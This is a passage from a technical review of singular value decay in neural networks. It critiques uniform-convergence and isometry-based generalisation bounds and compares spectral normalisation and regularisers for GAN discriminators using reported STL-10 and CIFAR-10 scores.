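Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the technique of proving that training and test error are close for every network in a class at once. They show how it fails with a classification task in which each input has a few informative coordinates and many that are pure noise. A linear classifier trained by one step of gradient descent learns the informative part, but its weights also retain some of the noise from the training examples. This has almost no effect on new inputs, whose noise is unrelated, so test error is tiny. However,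 reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a dataset that is just as probable as the original, and the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound must hold for such datasets too. Even if the class is restricted to classifiers that training produces, all with test error below some small ε, the bound on the gap cannot go below 1 − ε.

They reproduced the effect with a two-layer ReLU network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, even with about 60,000 training points.

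The paper also notes limits to the objection. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. The impossibility result covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, though almost all existing techniques produce bounds of this kind. The result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Spectrum control is also explicit regularisation, so its effect here is an open question. Capping every spectral norm at 1 would stop P growing with sample size, but the margin might shrink instead, and the bounds depend on the ratio of the two.

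Two of the approaches above avoid part of the problem. Arora and colleagues apply the counting argument only to the compressed network, which may have lost the harmful residue. In the linear example, deleting the noise coordinates gives a classifier with a good bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no such bound can extend to the original classifier. In the rank-based version of the bound by Ledent and colleagues, norms appear only inside logarithms, so growing norms increase the bound only slightly. It would shrink with more data if the rank of the weights did not rise too fast. But it still relies on uniform convergence, so it could not give a useful guarantee in examples like these.

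The objection is weaker against the GAN theorem, where the distance between distributions is defined as the worst case over all permitted discriminators. Controlling all of them at once is therefore part of the problem as well as a method of proof.

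## Theoretical arguments for keeping singular values nearly equal

When the spectral norms are fixed, norm-based generalisation bounds either get worse under slow singular value decay or do not depend on it. In *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2019) derived a bound for classifiers that is smallest when the nonzero singular values of each layer are all equal. This is the strongest theoretical case for a flat spectrum, but a layer with only one nonzero singular value can reach the same minimum, and the argument has a gap where it moves from linear to ReLU networks. The arguments specific to GANs show that a flatter spectrum can help a discriminator detect what the generator leaves out, which is different from generalising. The best-established benefit of nearly equal singular values is faster training.

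### The isometry bound

An isometry is a map that preserves distances. A map T is a δ-isometry if it changes no distance by more than δ:

−δ ≤ ‖Tx − Tx′‖ − ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ, for all inputs x and x′.

In a network without nonlinearities, each layer multiplies the length of the difference x − x′ by a factor between its smallest and largest singular values. All the layers together multiply it by a factor between ∏σ_min and ∏σ_max, the products of those values over the layers. If no input is longer than b, no two inputs are more than 2b apart. Lemma 3.1 of Jia and colleagues therefore gives

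δ = 2b · max( |∏σ_max − 1|, |∏σ_min − 1| ).

Here σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value, and the lemma covers only differences between inputs that the network does not erase.

A ReLU network multiplies its input by a single matrix as long as the same units stay active. Jia and colleagues cover the input space with balls of diameter γ, small enough that the network is linear in every ball containing a training example. They then compare each new example with a training example in the same ball.

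Suppose both examples are cats. If the network stretches the distance between them, the new cat may land far from the familiar one, and the classifier may get it wrong. Now suppose the training example is a cat and the new one is a fox that looks much like it. Stretching does no harm here, but shrinking might, because the classifier has to give different labels to two nearly identical sets of features. Theorem 3.2 accounts for both cases. With probability at least 1 − ν, the gap between average loss on the training data and on new data is at most

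max{ A(γ + δ), PE(δ) } + M√( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/ν)) / n ).

K is the number of balls, n the number of training examples, M the largest possible loss, and A the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the network's features. The pairwise error PE(δ) is the largest difference in loss between two examples that are within γ of each other and whose features are between γ − δ and γ + δ apart. A larger δ admits more pairs, so for a given network PE(δ) cannot decrease as δ grows.

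By Lemma 3.5, for δ to be zero, the nonzero singular values within each layer must all be equal, and their products across layers must be 1. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to set every singular value to 1. Jia and colleagues use this result to motivate Singular Value Bounding, a training method that keeps all singular values in a narrow band around 1.

They describe the theorem as only an incremental improvement on a version that considers stretching alone. That version needs separate balls for each class, so ten classes require ten times as many balls.

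The number of balls, K, also makes the bound very large. If the data vary in ten dimensions and each dimension needs ten balls, K is 10¹⁰. With 50,000 training examples, the second term alone is more than 500 times the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore useful at most as a guide to design, and only if it allows a fair comparison between networks. PE(δ) depends on the network by definition, although Jia and colleagues write that everything in the bound except γ and δ is independent of it. A network that moves similar-looking cats and foxes further apart has a larger δ than a perfect isometry because it distorts distances, but its pairwise error may be smaller.

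### How equal the singular values must be

Small differences between singular values compound with depth. If a network has seven layers whose singular values all lie between 0.78 and 1, each layer's spectrum is close to flat. A 512-by-512 layer with values spread evenly over that range has a stable rank of about 408. But 0.78⁷ is about 0.18, so the network could shrink some distances by 82 per cent, and δ is about 1.65b. To guarantee that no distance shrinks by more than 10 per cent, every singular value would have to be at least 0.985.

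If the kth singular value of each layer is instead 1/k, the smallest is 1/512 and its seventh power is practically zero, so δ is practically 2b, the worst possible value when all spectral norms are 1. The nearly flat network's δ is only about 18 per cent lower. The lemma therefore gives a strong reason to prefer exact equality, but only a weak reason to prefer slow decay to fast decay.

### Equal values in a low-rank layer

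Because σ_min is the smallest nonzero singular value, a layer can reach the optimum while discarding most of its input. Suppose each of seven layers has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and all seven keep the same r directions. Both products are then 1 and δ is 0, even when r = 1 and the stable rank is therefore 1. By contrast, if 511 singular values in each layer are 1 and the last is 0.5, the stable rank is above 511, but ∏σ_min is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, and δ is about 1.98b. Lowering the last value in each layer to 0 would reduce δ from nearly its maximum to its minimum.

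This would be an argument for rank-one layers if the theorem did not assume that inputs within each ball containing a training example differ only in directions that the network keeps. Jia and colleagues justify this assumption by calling differences that vanish inside the network trivial and of no practical interest. But if a cat and a fox differ only in a direction that vanishes, the network gives them identical features, which is the most extreme case of the shrinking that the theorem was meant to penalise.

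The assumption requires the network to keep enough directions to span the differences between neighbouring inputs. If these differences span 20 directions, a layer of width 512 can reach the optimum with 20 singular values at 1 and 492 at 0, a spectrum that does not decay slowly. The theorem therefore supports equal singular values among the directions kept, but it gives no reason to keep more directions than the differences span.

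### The step to ReLU networks

Lemma 3.1 has another problem when layers discard directions. Suppose the first layer keeps only the component of its input along one direction, and the second keeps only the component along a direction 60 degrees away. Each has a single nonzero singular value, equal to 1, so the lemma gives δ = 0. Yet a difference of length 1 along the first direction has length cos 60° = 0.5 after the second layer. The proof assumes that each layer's output lies within the directions the next layer keeps. This is guaranteed if all the matrices are square and have full rank. It can fail even without zero singular values if one layer increases the dimension and the next reduces it, since the second may discard part of the first layer's output.

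This problem arises constantly in ReLU networks, because an inactive unit has the same effect as deleting a row of the weight matrix. Suppose a network has two layers of two units each, with orthogonal weights, and the second layer rotates its input clockwise by 60 degrees. If the second unit of the first layer is inactive, neighbouring inputs differ only along the first axis when they reach the second layer. The rotation turns the vector (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.87), and the ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, halving the length of the difference. All the singular values of both weight matrices are 1, so Lemma 3.4, which extends the isometry result to ReLU networks, wrongly gives δ = 0.

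*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) calculates how severe the effect is in large networks with random weights. It studies the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input change the output. A network has dynamical isometry if all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1. With orthogonal weights and ReLU units, half of which are active on average, the mean squared singular value halves at every layer, so after seven layers it is 1/128. Small changes in half the input directions then have no effect on the output, and changes in the rest shrink to about an eighth of their length on average.

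Multiplying the weights by √2 restores the mean squared singular value to 1 but does not make the singular values equal. According to Pennington and colleagues' formulas, the variance of the squared singular values still grows with the number of layers, L. It equals L for orthogonal weights and 2L for Gaussian weights. They conclude that ReLU networks cannot achieve dynamical isometry, whereas networks with S-shaped nonlinearities can if their weights are orthogonal.

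The GroupSort nonlinearity avoids the problem because it divides a layer's units into small groups and sorts the values in each group, which rearranges the values without deleting any. If the weight matrices are square and orthogonal, every layer then preserves the length of small differences almost everywhere. But Theorem 3.2 is about ReLU networks, where a flat weight spectrum does not imply the isometry that the bound depends on.

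### Whether a classifier should preserve distances

An isometry bound, even if correct, does not show that distances between inputs are worth preserving. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted by a few pixels, can differ more in their pixel values than photographs of a dog and a wolf in the same pose. A good classifier has to bring the first pair closer together and move the second pair further apart.

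A network that preserves small distances can still map distant inputs to the same output. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it preserves small distances on either side, yet it sends 3 and −3 to the same point. A deep network can fold its input space this way many times. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proves that networks with orthonormal weight matrices and GroupSort activations can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 as closely as desired. Equal singular values are therefore compatible with a very flexible classifier, at least with the right nonlinearity.

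Within a small ball, however, an isometry passes on every direction at the same strength, including those that carry only noise. The compression argument for low stable rank gives a better guarantee when a layer passes on its actual inputs more strongly than random noise. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026) argue for near-isometry on other grounds, as a good state for a network to be in before it trains on a task. They expect training to then specialise the network towards the directions that matter for that task. On this view, some inequality among singular values is a normal result of learning.

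### What a discriminator can detect

Jiang and colleagues argue that slow singular value decay in GAN discriminators encourages the network to capture as many features as possible, while still allowing its neurons to be correlated. They do not prove this, but a small example shows how it could work.

Suppose the real data form two equal clusters at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the generator produces only the first. A discriminator can detect the missing cluster by giving each point a score equal to minus its second coordinate. The average score is then 0 for real data and −1 for generated data, a difference of 1, which is the most that a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows. If the first layer passes the second coordinate with a singular value of 0.1, and every later layer has spectral norm at most 1, the difference is at most 0.1. Without the limit on later layers, one of them could multiply the weak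 signal by ten. If the singular value is 0, the scores are identical and the generator receives no gradient towards the missing cluster.

The example supports slow decay if the missing variety lies along directions that would otherwise be weak. Whether it usually does has to be tested, because weak directions may also carry noise. Flat hidden layers also have a limited effect, because the discriminator outputs a single number and so its gradient for any one image points in a single direction, however many directions the hidden layers keep. Keeping more directions active can only let the gradient vary more from one image to another.

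Jiang and colleagues also appeal to D-optimal design, a principle for choosing experiments so that the parameters of a statistical model can be estimated as precisely as possible. It maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the experiments provide about the parameters. By analogy, they add a term to the discriminator's objective that favours a large determinant of WᵀW, the product of the squared singular values. The statistical guarantee does not carry over, because W contains the parameters, whereas the matrix in D-optimal design describes the experiments. The analogy also does not favour slow decay in particular. With the largest singular value capped at 1, the product is greatest when all of them are 1, which is the orthogonal case that Jiang and colleagues consider too restrictive. Any remaining decay comes from the compromise with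 the rest of the GAN objective.

A more rigorous argument starts from the discriminator's capacity, meaning its number of parameters. Arora and colleagues prove that, for any true distribution, a generator that outputs only about p/ε² different images can come within ε of that distribution as measured by every discriminator with p parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. Giving the discriminator more real images does not help. A class of discriminators must therefore be rich enough to detect missing variety. Jiang and colleagues cite this requirement when they conjecture that slow singular value decay prevents mode collapse.

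The theorem does not involve singular values. Its limit depends on the discriminator's parameter count, which is the same whether the singular values decay quickly or are all equal. Singular values clearly affect the limit only if some are exactly zero, which reduces the number of effective parameters. For example, if every layer were a 512 by 512 matrix of rank 10, the discriminator would have about 1/26 as many effective parameters, and a generator could fool it with correspondingly fewer images.

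The limit is also one-sided and loose. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, it is about 100 million images, ignoring constants. The theorem shows that the discriminator cannot reliably detect a lack of variety above that number, but does not show whether it would detect one below it.

The neural net distance of Arora and colleagues generalises once the training sample contains about p/ε² images, where p is the number of discriminator parameters and ε is the allowed error, so more parameters require more data. If slow singular value decay gives the discriminator more usable capacity, this theory predicts that it will compare distributions more strictly but need more data to generalise.

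Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs*, offer a corollary about a single linear layer that never increases a distance. They state that it reaches "the supremum of the Lipschitz constraint" when all its singular values are 1. The proof writes an input as coordinates yᵢ along the layer's input directions, so that

‖Wx‖² = σ₁²y₁² + σ₂²y₂² + … and ‖x‖² = y₁² + y₂² + …

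The two sums are equal for every input only if every σᵢ is 1, so such a layer preserves all lengths only if its spectrum is flat. But σ₁ = 1 is enough to make them equal for an input along the first singular direction. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 for the spectrum (1, 0, 0) as well as for (1, 1, 1).

A layer with more inputs than outputs cannot meet the condition. A convolution kernel reshaped to 128 by 576 has at most 128 nonzero singular values, so at least 448 input directions are mapped to zero. The corollary also does not involve training data, generators or mode collapse. Liu and colleagues connect it to GANs by noting that a layer with one nonzero singular value uses only one direction. They also derive the gradient of their training method and argue from it that the method prevents the spectrum from collapsing by keeping the weights from concentrating in one direction. Their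 evidence that a collapsed spectrum causes mode collapse is experimental.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* strengthens this idea. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference in average score that any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can produce. In the two-cluster example, the best such function changes by 1 for each unit of distance along the second coordinate. A network whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 can match this slope only if each layer preserves the gradient's length. Orthonormal matrices with GroupSort do this for every gradient direction, and in experiments such networks estimated Wasserstein distances better than existing architectures.

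This helps in measuring distance but makes generalisation harder. Arora and colleagues proved that the Wasserstein distance itself does not generalise when the number of samples grows only polynomially with the dimension. A class of discriminators shares more of this weakness as it comes closer to containing every function with Lipschitz constant 1.

### Faster training and better generalisation

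Equal singular values have a clearer benefit during training. The error signal travels backwards through the same matrices as the forward signal, so gradients vanish with depth if the layers shrink most directions and explode if they stretch them. Jia and colleagues note that this does not explain better test accuracy, so they sought a separate generalisation bound.

A deep linear network that starts with orthogonal weights needs the same number of passes over the training data whatever its depth. With Gaussian weights, the number of passes depends on depth, even when the weights are scaled to keep the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian at 1. Pennington and colleagues show that, under this scaling, the largest squared singular value grows to about 2.7 times the number of layers. At 200 layers, the largest singular value is about 23, while many others are close to zero. A learning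 rate low enough for the strongest direction therefore makes learning in the weakest directions far too slow.

They also trained nonlinear networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10. The closer a network was to dynamical isometry at the start, the faster it learned, and this held across optimisers. But they measured learning by performance on test data, and a network that fits its training data sooner also has a higher test score at any given moment, whether or not its generalisation gap is smaller. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) also concerns training. It relaxes dynamical isometry to a weaker condition and motivates that condition with networks of up to 200 layers.

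Results on very wide networks suggest that a flat spectrum at the start of training does little for generalisation by itself. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that orthogonal and Gaussian starting weights give the same neural tangent kernel at infinite width. This kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the outputs for others, and in that limit it largely determines the trained network's predictions. The kernels match even though the spectra are very different, with a stable rank equal to the width for an orthogonal matrix and about a quarter of the width for a large square Gaussian one. Any lasting difference in generalisation would have to come from finite width or from keeping the singular values equal throughout training.

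Rosseau and colleagues keep the singular values nearly equal throughout, to preserve a network's plasticity, which is its ability to learn new tasks after many earlier ones. Their argument also uses the neural tangent kernel. Let λ_max and λ_min be the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues. Stable training requires a learning rate of at most about 1/λ_max, so progress in the slowest direction is at best proportional to λ_min/λ_max. This ratio is greatest when all the eigenvalues are equal, and layers that preserve lengths help keep them equal.

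To apply this to ordinary networks, they use the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. The condition number of a layer with its nonlinearity is at most the condition number of the weight matrix times that of the nonlinearity, so a weight matrix with equal singular values adds no distortion. However, the inequality gives no useful bound for a ReLU layer with an inactive unit, because the nonlinearity's smallest singular value is then zero. Keeping singular values nearly equal is still reasonable in such networks, but this argument doesn't guarantee that it helps.

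In experiments by Rosseau and colleagues, a penalty on the difference between each squared singular value and 1 preserved plasticity well. On sequences of 1,000 image tasks with rearranged pixels or shuffled class labels, their methods scored higher on held-out data than earlier ones, though only narrowly with shuffled labels. They take this as evidence that their methods improve generalisation, but better fitting alone could explain the higher scores, because a network that has lost its plasticity fits each new task badly and so also scores badly on held-out data.

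Another of their experiments tested only how well networks fit their training data. The networks had to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images, with new labels in each of 200 successive tasks, and those with nearly equal singular values again did best. Because the labels were random, a network with 100 per cent accuracy on the training data would still be only about 10 per cent accurate on new data, the same as guessing among ten classes.

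## Slowing the decay in GAN discriminators by reparameterising the weights

Theory does not settle whether a GAN discriminator benefits from slow singular value decay, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. In the original experiments, Jiang and colleagues reparameterised each weight matrix so that its singular values could be trained directly. On STL-10, the harder of their two small-image datasets, discriminators with slow decay gave clearly better inception scores and FIDs than those with fast decay. On CIFAR-10 the gain was slight, and with a larger network slow decay did worse. Some of the gain on STL-10 may come from the reparameterisation itself or from the overall scale of the weights, because the experiments do not fully separate these effects from that of decay.

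### The puzzle on STL-10

Spectral normalisation needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix at each training step, and finding it exactly takes a singular value decomposition, which is slow. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced a cheaper version for discriminators, SN-GAN, which relies on power iteration. It keeps a unit vector u for each weight matrix W and performs two operations:

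v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖.

Each round of power iteration brings u and v closer to the singular vectors for the largest singular value, which uᵀWv estimates. Because the weights change only a little between training steps, Miyato and colleagues run a single round per step, starting from the previous step's u.

Jiang and colleagues compared SN-GAN, which divides the weights by an approximate spectral norm, with two stricter methods on STL-10. SN-GAN reached an inception score of 8.83. Dividing by the exact spectral norm gave 8.69, and orthogonal regularisation, which pushes every singular value towards 1, gave 8.77.

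Jiang and colleagues looked for the reason in the spectra. On their conference poster, they describe the decay as slow under power iteration, fast under exact normalisation and absent under orthogonal regularisation, and conclude that slow decay works better than either alternative. Their explanation is that one round of power iteration consistently underestimates the spectral norm, so dividing by the estimate raises the lower-ranking singular values towards 1. They conjectured that deliberately controlling the whole spectrum would improve GANs further.

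Three scores are weak evidence for such a conjecture. The gap between 8.83 and 8.77 is smaller than each score's standard deviation of 0.07. SN-GAN also has the worst FID, at 45.5, against 44.8 for exact normalisation and 44.5 for orthogonal regularisation. Miyato and colleagues had already compared SN-GAN with orthogonal regularisation on STL-10, using the same discriminator design. After 100,000 generator updates, orthogonal regularisation scored 8.56 and SN-GAN 8.28. After 200,000, they were about equal, at 8.67 and 8.69. Jiang and colleagues' score for SN-GAN is 0.14 higher than that 8.69, with the same network and number of updates but a different learning rate. This difference is as large as the gap between approximate and exact normalisation.

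The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Power iteration cannot overestimate the spectral norm, because W stretches no unit vector by more than σ₁. Dividing by an underestimate enlarges all the singular values by the same factor, so it does not change the decay. The error is also small, since Miyato and colleagues found that the spectral norms after division mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, apart from two layers early in training. If power iteration slows the decay, it must do so gradually, by changing what the discriminator learns.

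### Other accounts of why spectral normalisation works

Miyato and colleagues designed the method to limit the discriminator's Lipschitz constant. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator scores an image by its log density among real images minus its log density among generated ones. The slope of this function has no upper limit, so an unrestricted discriminator can give the generator erratic gradients. If the two distributions do not overlap, a perfect discriminator can be flat around every image, which gives the generator no gradient.

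They also argue that spectral normalisation lets the discriminator use many features. They contrast it with weight normalisation, which sets the length of every row of W to 1. For a matrix with 512 rows, the squared singular values then add up to 512. If all 512 singular values are equal, each is 1 and the layer can't stretch any input. If only one is nonzero, it is √512, or about 22.6. A discriminator that needs strong responses therefore gains by concentrating on one direction. Under spectral normalisation, the largest singular value is 1 whatever the others are, so the discriminator can use many directions without weakening its strongest response.

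Their trained networks fit this argument. In the first five layers, the squared singular values were concentrated in a few components under weight normalisation and under weight clipping, which caps each individual weight. They were spread more evenly under spectral normalisation. In the last convolutional layer, however, SN-GAN used fewer than 100 of 512 directions. When Miyato and colleagues widened that layer, SN-GAN's scores held up, while those of orthogonal regularisation fell. They suggest that orthogonal regularisation forces the discriminator to use dimensions it should discard. If so, fast decay in the last convolutional layer is harmless or even useful.

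A gradient calculation in the same paper suggests how normalisation could slow decay during training. Let G be the direction in which the GAN objective pushes the normalised matrix W/σ₁. Differentiating through the division gives the update direction for W itself:

(1/σ₁) · (G − λ·u₁v₁ᵀ).

Here u₁ and v₁ are the first singular vectors, and λ measures how much the objective would gain if the layer's output grew in its current direction. When λ is positive, the second term limits the growth of the largest singular value.

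Suppose a matrix has singular values 1 and 0.5, and G pushes both upwards with strength 1. Then λ is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the net push is −0.5 on the first value and 1 on the second. A step of size 0.1 takes them to 0.95 and 0.6, so their ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.63. The pseudocode that Jiang and colleagues give for exact normalisation instead updates the singular values without the λ term and then divides them by the largest. The same push takes them to 1.1 and 0.6 before the division, a ratio of 0.55. If their code follows the pseudocode, the exact method may have shown faster decay because this term was missing, not because it measured the spectral norm accurately.

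Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, argue that spectral normalisation helps by keeping gradients from exploding or vanishing. Their explanation does not involve singular value decay. If every layer has spectral norm at most 1 and the discriminator's output is linear, the gradient of the output with respect to any one normalised weight matrix has norm at most ‖x‖, where x is the input, and the gradient for all L layers together has norm at most √L·‖x‖. To study vanishing gradients, they consider an m-by-n matrix with independent random entries of mean zero. Dividing it by its spectral norm leaves entries with variance at most 1/max(m, n). For Gaussian entries, the variance is also at least a constant times this limit divided by log min(m, n), so the weights do not become too small either. LeCun initialisation, a long-established way to choose starting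 weights, uses nearly the same variance to keep signals at a steady size. The theorem covers only random weights, but in experiments by Lin and colleagues the upper limit held throughout training.

SN-GAN divides the weights by the spectral norm of the reshaped kernel, although the norm of the convolution itself bounds the Lipschitz constant. Dividing by the convolution's norm should be better in theory, but on CIFAR-10 it made gradients vanish and lowered the inception score. Lin and colleagues' account explains this result, because the convolution's norm is the larger of the two and dividing by it leaves smaller weights. When they multiplied those weights by 1.75, which compounds to a factor of about 50 over seven layers, the score and the gradients became similar to SN-GAN's.

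They then multiplied SN-GAN's own normalised weights by a constant. With a suitable constant, this raised the inception score on STL-10 from 9.05 to 9.28 and lowered FID from 44.35 to 43.52. The multiplication itself does not change the ratios between singular values, though training may change them afterwards. Scale alone can therefore produce gains large enough to matter in this literature. It could also explain the original puzzle, because if power iteration leaves each spectral norm at 1.05 instead of 1, seven layers can magnify a signal by a factor of up to 1.4.

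Lin and colleagues regard gradient control as only one reason why spectral normalisation succeeds. A later version of their paper cites Fang, Schwing and Sun, who found that the condition numbers of the weight matrices can remain large under spectral normalisation and make training unstable.

### Making the singular values trainable

To control the whole spectrum, Jiang and colleagues replace every weight matrix in the discriminator with a product of three matrices:

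W = UEVᵀ.

This is the form of a singular value decomposition, so the diagonal entries e₁, e₂, … of E are the singular values of W as long as the columns of U and V stay perpendicular and have length 1. The network learns U, E and V directly and multiplies them to compute W. Training can then penalise small singular values through the entries of E, without decomposing W.

Gradient steps would soon spoil the perpendicular columns. Miyato and colleagues had considered the same form and remarked that training it faithfully is not simple. Jiang and colleagues settle for an approximation by adding a penalty for each layer,

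λ( ‖UᵀU − I‖_F² + ‖VᵀV − I‖_F² ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ is now the strength of the penalty, which they set to 10. Each term is zero only when the columns are exactly perpendicular and of length 1. After 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10, both squared norms were below 0.0001 in every layer. The entries of E also matched the true singular values of the product to within about 0.0002, so the method does control what it is meant to control.

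The new form has more parameters than the ordinary one. In the last convolutional layer of Jiang and colleagues' seven-layer discriminator, the reshaped kernel is a 512-by-2,304 matrix with about 1.18 million entries. U, E and V together have about 1.44 million, or 22 per cent more. Jiang and colleagues report that a training step takes a similar time with either form. In every layer, all the entries of E start at 1, so these discriminators begin training with a flat spectrum.

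### Constraints and regularisers

Some of the methods that Jiang and colleagues tested in this form control only the largest singular value. Exact spectral normalisation divides all the entries of E by the largest, while the spectral constraint clips each entry to the range from 0 to 1. Both keep the spectral norm at or below 1, but they affect the other singular values differently. If training raises the singular values of a layer from (1, 0.8) to (1.25, 1), normalisation returns them to (1, 0.8), whereas clipping gives (1, 1). Singular values tended to grow during training, so the constraint produced spectra with almost no decay.

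The Lipschitz regulariser is looser still, because it adds up the logarithms of the layers' largest singular values and penalises the sum only when it is positive. One layer's largest singular value may therefore be 2 if another's is 0.5. This method also produced almost no decay.

The other two regularisers act on the whole spectrum. The D-optimal regulariser adds, for every layer except the last, the penalty

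−(log e₁ + log e₂ + … + log e_r),

where r is the number of singular values. The derivative of −log e is −1/e, so the penalty pushes each singular value upwards with strength 1/e. For the spectrum (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125), the pushes are 1, 2, 4 and 8: the smallest value receives eight times as strong a push as the largest.

The regulariser needs a limit on the spectral norm, because minimising the penalty alone would increase the weights indefinitely. Doubling all 512 singular values of a layer lowers the penalty by 512 × log 2, or about 355, and doubling them again lowers it by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues use exact spectral normalisation as the limit. In the example, a plain gradient step of size 0.01 gives (1.01, 0.52, 0.29, 0.205). Dividing by 1.01 then gives roughly (1, 0.515, 0.287, 0.203), and the stable rank has risen from 1.33 to 1.39.

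In practice Jiang and colleagues trained E with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, so the smallest value would not move eight times as far per step. The factor of eight still matters for the balance between the penalty and the GAN objective. If the objective pulls a singular value e down with constant strength g, and the penalty has weight γ, the two cancel at e = γ/g. With γ = 1, which they used, a pull of strength 4 leaves the singular value at 0.25 instead of zero.

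The divergence regulariser steers the spectrum towards a chosen curve. To define the curve, Jiang and colleagues draw a number z from a normal distribution with mean zero and take 1 − min(|z|, 1). Most draws lie near 1 and progressively fewer lie further below it. With p as the density of this reference distribution, the penalty for a layer is the average over k of

log[ 1 / ( (r − 1) × gap_k × p(e_k) ) ],

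where gap_k is the distance between neighbouring singular values. The factor p(e_k) draws the values towards 1, where the density is highest. The gap keeps them apart, because the penalty becomes infinite if two neighbouring values coincide. The regulariser therefore favours a spectrum that is close to flat but never exactly flat. It requires values between 0 and 1, so Jiang and colleagues combine it with the spectral constraint.

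### The scores

The main comparison used a convolutional GAN with a five-layer generator and a seven-layer discriminator, not counting the discriminator's output layer. Jiang and colleagues trained each version ten times from different random starts, for 100,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 on STL-10. They reimplemented the competing methods in the same software, including WGAN-GP, which limits the discriminator's Lipschitz constant by penalising its gradients, without directly constraining its weights. The decay column below follows their description of the spectra.

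| Method | Form of the weights | Decay | Inception score, STL-10 | FID, STL-10 | Inception score, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | W | not reported | 8.42 | 54.1 | 6.72 | 39.0 |
| Orthogonal regularisation | W | none | 8.77 | 44.5 | 7.31 | 25.7 |
| SN-GAN | W | slow | 8.83 | 45.5 | 7.39 | 24.7 |
| Exact spectral normalisation | UEVᵀ | fast | 8.69 | 44.8 | 7.35 | 25.2 |
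| Spectral constraint | UEVᵀ | almost none | 8.97 | 44.0 | 7.43 | 24.8 |
| Lipschitz regulariser | UEVᵀ | almost none | 8.99 | 45.3 | 7.43 | 24.1 |
| Constraint + divergence | UEVᵀ | slow | 9.21 | 41.9 | 7.44 | 24.3 |
| Normalisation + D-optimal | UEVᵀ | slow | 9.25 | 40.5 | 7.48 | 23.0 |

The D-optimal regulariser had the best score in every column. On STL-10 it beat SN-GAN by 0.42 in inception score, about five times the standard deviation of either method, and by 5 points in FID. On CIFAR-10 the lead in inception score was only 0.09, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06.

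Jiang and colleagues also tested a ResNet, a deeper design whose shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. Because they had limited computing power, they tried only the D-optimal regulariser. It did better than SN-GAN on STL-10, with an inception score of 9.65 against 9.15 and an FID of 39.9 against 43.0. It did worse on CIFAR-10, with an inception score of 8.06 against 8.21 and an FID of 20.5 against 19.5. Orthogonal regularisation had the lowest inception score of the three on both datasets, 8.83 on STL-10 and 7.90 on CIFAR-10.

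The last test used ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The generator produced images of a requested class, and the discriminator received the class label along with each image. The D-optimal regulariser again reached a higher inception score than SN-GAN. Jiang and colleagues report no FID for this experiment.

The D-optimal regulariser produced its largest gain on the STL-10 ResNet, whose discriminator ends in a block of width 1,024, twice the width of the convolutional network's last layer. Miyato and colleagues' warning about wide final layers suggested that pushing up small singular values could do harm there, and orthogonal regularisation did fall behind. The D-optimal regulariser pushes strongly only on very small values, so it can preserve a direction without forcing it to full strength.

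### Decay, parameterisation and scale

The four UEVᵀ methods that keep every layer's spectral norm at or below 1 give the clearest support for the slow-decay hypothesis. Their inception scores on STL-10 rise and then fall as the decay becomes faster: 8.97 with almost no decay, 9.21 with the divergence regulariser, 9.25 with the D-optimal regulariser and 8.69 with fast decay. FID, for which lower is better, also improves and then worsens, at 44.0, 41.9, 40.5 and 44.8. Adding the D-optimal regulariser to exact normalisation slowed the decay and raised the inception score by 0.56. This comparison is especially useful because both versions use the same form of the weights and the same rule for the spectral norm.

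Both versions also start with a flat spectrum, so the starting weights cannot explain that difference. Jiang and colleagues report that after 5,000 steps the singular values already decayed slowly in the D-optimal discriminator but still decayed fast in SN-GAN's, and they attribute their GAN's faster improvement to this. However, SN-GAN does not start with all its singular values at 1, so some of its early disadvantage may come from its initialisation.

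The evidence that slow decay beats no decay is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the divergence regulariser left the singular values of every layer between roughly 0.78 and 1, with a mean of about 0.94. The stable rank was about 89 per cent of its maximum in most layers. These weight matrices are close to orthogonal, and the decay on STL-10 was very similar. Yet on STL-10 this method scored 9.21, while plain orthogonal regularisation, which kept the singular values between about 0.994 and 1.006, scored 8.77. If the spectrum explains the whole difference, a slight departure from flatness raised the score by 0.44 points, more than SN-GAN's improvement over WGAN-GP.

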